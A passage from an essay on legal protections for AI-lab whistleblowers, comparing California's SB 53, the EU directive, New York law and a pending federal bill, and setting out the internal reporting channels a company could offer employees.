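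On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so it has not cut off outside evaluators, which three researchers had feared it would do. But the terms are restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that the evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal chat system, and that all three researchers consider the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

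### What the law protects

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues able to investigate |
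| EU Whistleblower Directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including likely future ones | The company or the authorities; the public in an emergency, or if nobody acts on a report |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
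| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in Congress) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress, and people in the company able to act |

SB 53 protects the narrowest group of employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act protects staff who assess risk, whereas Davis's duty falls most heavily on those who make models more powerful, such as Coxon. Other employees in California must rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. As Sayidali and colleagues note, SB 53 also protects warnings of danger only if the danger meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on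 Hugging Face and warned of it might not have been protected.

The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, asked AI workers on 17 September to report dangerous or potentially illegal conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). According to Mondaq, her office opened a confidential portal for these reports. Workers' protection from retaliation still comes from labour law, however.

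The federal bill would protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

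Neither the American measures nor the Right to Warn letter would have protected Kokotajlo's freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, because they protect only reports to officials and managers. Coxon would fall outside SB 53 because of his job. The federal bill would have covered him if he had taken his fears to Congress or a federal agency, but not for his post on X. The EU directive can protect public warnings, but only about breaches of EU law and only from people whose jobs are connected with the EU.

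The three researchers come closest to being covered. They worked on safety, and two of them say they raised concerns inside the company. Under SB 53, they would first have to persuade a court that less readable reasoning posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If they then showed that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The federal bill's lower threshold would make the first step easier. Neither measure would protect their conversations with Greenblatt.

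Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to their managers, federal agencies or Congress. It could cover an employee who reported evidence that Amodei never meant to spend "as long as is necessary" on safety.

### Whether a candid company still needs whistleblowers

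Employees have much less to reveal when their company publishes their objections. Coxon's claim that executives hide their fears would have convinced few people if every company had published its leaders' estimates of the risk.

But employees' warnings remain necessary even when a company is candid, because management can disclose only what reaches it. At Textron, a company lawyer apparently never passed on the request for a better golf-car warning, so even an honest board could not have disclosed it. Managers may also sincerely judge a finding unimportant when the person who made it disagrees. And outsiders have little reason to believe that a company is candid unless its employees are free to contradict it.

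A company can still ask employees to try its own channels before going to the press, if those channels offer:

- anonymity that employees can verify for themselves
- a route to the board that avoids the manager whose project is in question
- a written answer, with reasons, by a fixed date
- written rules on which outsiders employees may talk to, about what, and by what means
- a contractual guarantee that raising a concern won't cost anyone their job, pay or shares.

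SB 53 requires part of this. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation and tell the directors about reports every quarter. A company that offers all five can reasonably ask an employee not to publish confidential details while it investigates, but only until the date it has set, and it should never ask her not to contact a regulator.

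The OpenAI dispute also needs somebody independent to settle it. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, and Balesni has invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns. Both sides could let a retired judge read the messages and the security team's file and publish a short finding on whether the researchers broke a rule they could have known about.
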